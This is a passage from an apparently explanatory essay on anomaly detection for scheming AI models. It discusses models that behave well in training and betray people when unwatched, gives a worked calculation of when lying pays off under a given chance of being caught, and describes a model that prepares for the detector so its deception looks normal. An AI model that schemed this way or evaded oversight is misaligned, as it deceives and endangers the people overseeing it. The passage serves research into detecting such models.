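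Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report a similar weakness in estimates of a model's confidence. Estimates from common methods look well calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when its estimated confidence is 80%, but they systematically violate the conditions for coherent probabilistic beliefs. In both cases the incoherence could come from the model or from how researchers measure its beliefs. If it comes from the model, that favours a method that doesn't require coherence, but in such a model one routine may also hold knowledge that another doesn't use.

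### A model with a hidden aim

So far, "the normal reason" has meant a reason for a forecast. The Alignment Research Center also hopes to detect an AI that makes a *decision* for an unusual reason, and one reader was suspicious of this shift. If people need a second AI to judge whether the first one reasons as usual, they may need a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI, because a program can check both the explanation and the part of it that fails. This stops the regress, but a decision depends on aims as well as beliefs, and a model can keep the same aim while its behaviour changes completely.

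Christiano hoped to distinguish a hostile model's honest forecasts from its betrayal by checking whether the change in its behavior came from its beliefs, as it would for forecasts, or from its strategy. Matolcsi objected that a model that schemes consistently always acts for the same reason, to gain power.

Xu's discussion with Filan of the model that waits until day 50 suggests a partial answer. Xu said that an explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include the claim that the date check always gives the same result, which is false on day 50. The explanation therefore fails on day 50, even though the model makes the same plan every day and one could say that its reasoning hasn't changed. The same test would catch an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder, the first time the answer is yes.

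The same reply works against Matolcsi's broad description. "The model seeks power" doesn't explain why its answers in training were true. The explanation also has to say that true answers were the best way to gain power on those occasions, which no longer holds when the model betrays people. The detector doesn't have to rule out the broad description, since it only needs one explanation that is adequate for the trusted set but fails tonight.

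A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose a model gains 10 units of power by falsely reporting that the diamond is safe, and loses 100 if people catch it. If it expects them to catch it with probability $p$, a lie is worth

$$10-100p.$$

On the trusted nights $p$ is never below 0.2, so a lie is worth −10 at best and the model tells the truth. On an unwatched night $p$ is 0.05, a lie is worth 5, and the model lies. It applies the same formula every time. But an explanation of the trusted nights can include the fact that lying was never worthwhile, which is false on the unwatched night.

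The difficulty is that harmless behaviour also depends on facts that later change. Suppose an honest model has always relied on the vault's ordinary door, because no robber had a drill that could get through it. When one does, the model builds a stronger door. An explanation that includes "the ordinary door is strong enough" fails too. The verdict therefore depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's reasons:

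| Which changes count as a new reason | Schemer lies on an unwatched night | Honest model builds a stronger door |
|---|---|---|
| Only a change in the model's aim | Passes | Passes |
| A change in its aim or in its decision to be honest | Flagged | Passes |
| A change in any decision that was constant in training | Flagged | Flagged |

People want the division in the middle row, which Matolcsi saw no reason to expect. Specifying it directly would require picking out the decision to be honest from all the others. Honesty means reporting what one believes, so someone would need a way to identify the model's beliefs. Christiano hopes to avoid this step because beliefs and strategy may affect the output through different parts of the computation. The explanation itself would then produce the right division, but no one has shown that it would.

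Even the middle row wouldn't cover every case Christiano had in mind. He also described an AI that predicts honestly but thinks it may be in a simulation designed to influence predictors like itself. At key moments it concludes that its simulators are likely to introduce errors, and it changes its forecasts accordingly. Christiano expected this to be an anomaly for the same reasons as deception, but the model is still honest, and its forecasts change entirely because of its beliefs. To detect this anomaly, the detector would have to separate beliefs about the vault from beliefs about simulators.

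Some proposals leave motives out. A reader of the Center's post worried that the method assumes the model is already aligned, since a misaligned model could behave well on the trusted set for bad reasons and later act on those same reasons. The reader suggested that this worry partly motivates work on measurement tampering, which studies why a model predicts certain measurements without trying to track its motives.

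Xu considered something similar when Filan's questions made him ask how people could know that a trusted set is clean if the AI always tries to make a diamond *appear* on camera. They could start with a policy with random weights, which is too incoherent to hack every sensor, so any diamond on camera must really be there. They could then check whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a trained policy. Xu found this complicated and preferred to start by assuming a benign predictor, though he thought that assumption unrealistic in many cases. Filan added that a system trained to predict might only pretend to be a predictor.

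### Why a coherent schemer may be harder to catch

A fragmented model might contain a separate routine for betrayal that was inactive throughout training. When that routine activates, it produces the output for the first time, which is the clearest kind of new mechanism. A coherent schemer may have no such routine. It uses one world model and one planning method to guard the diamond, judge whether anyone is watching and decide what to report. When it betrays, the only change may be the result of a comparison it has made many times before.

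Suppose such a planner makes 1,000 comparisons a night, and each one came out the same way on every trusted night. On a harmless but unfamiliar night, ten of them come out differently. On the night of the betrayal, the same ten change, along with the comparison between lying and telling the truth. A detector that flags any change flags both nights, and one that tolerates eleven changes passes both. A detector could reliably separate the two nights only if it treated the comparison about lying as special, and nothing in the trusted set singles that comparison out.

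The same coherent picture of the world makes an honest model easier to check. If all the forecasts depend on one variable for the diamond's safety, a new defence can affect them through a familiar route, and no routine hides a theft from the others. But combining a coherent picture with a hidden aim may make a betrayal harder to distinguish from ordinary adaptation.

A coherent schemer could also prepare for the detector. Another reader of the Center's post imagined a model that has read about anomaly detection and therefore lets deceptive reasoning influence its outputs during training, making that reasoning part of the normal explanation. Christiano wasn't sure he fully understood the example, but he thought the method could handle it. His rule would help if some adequate explanation of the trusted set leaves out the deceptive reasoning, but not if the model has made that reasoning necessary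 to explain its ordinary outputs.
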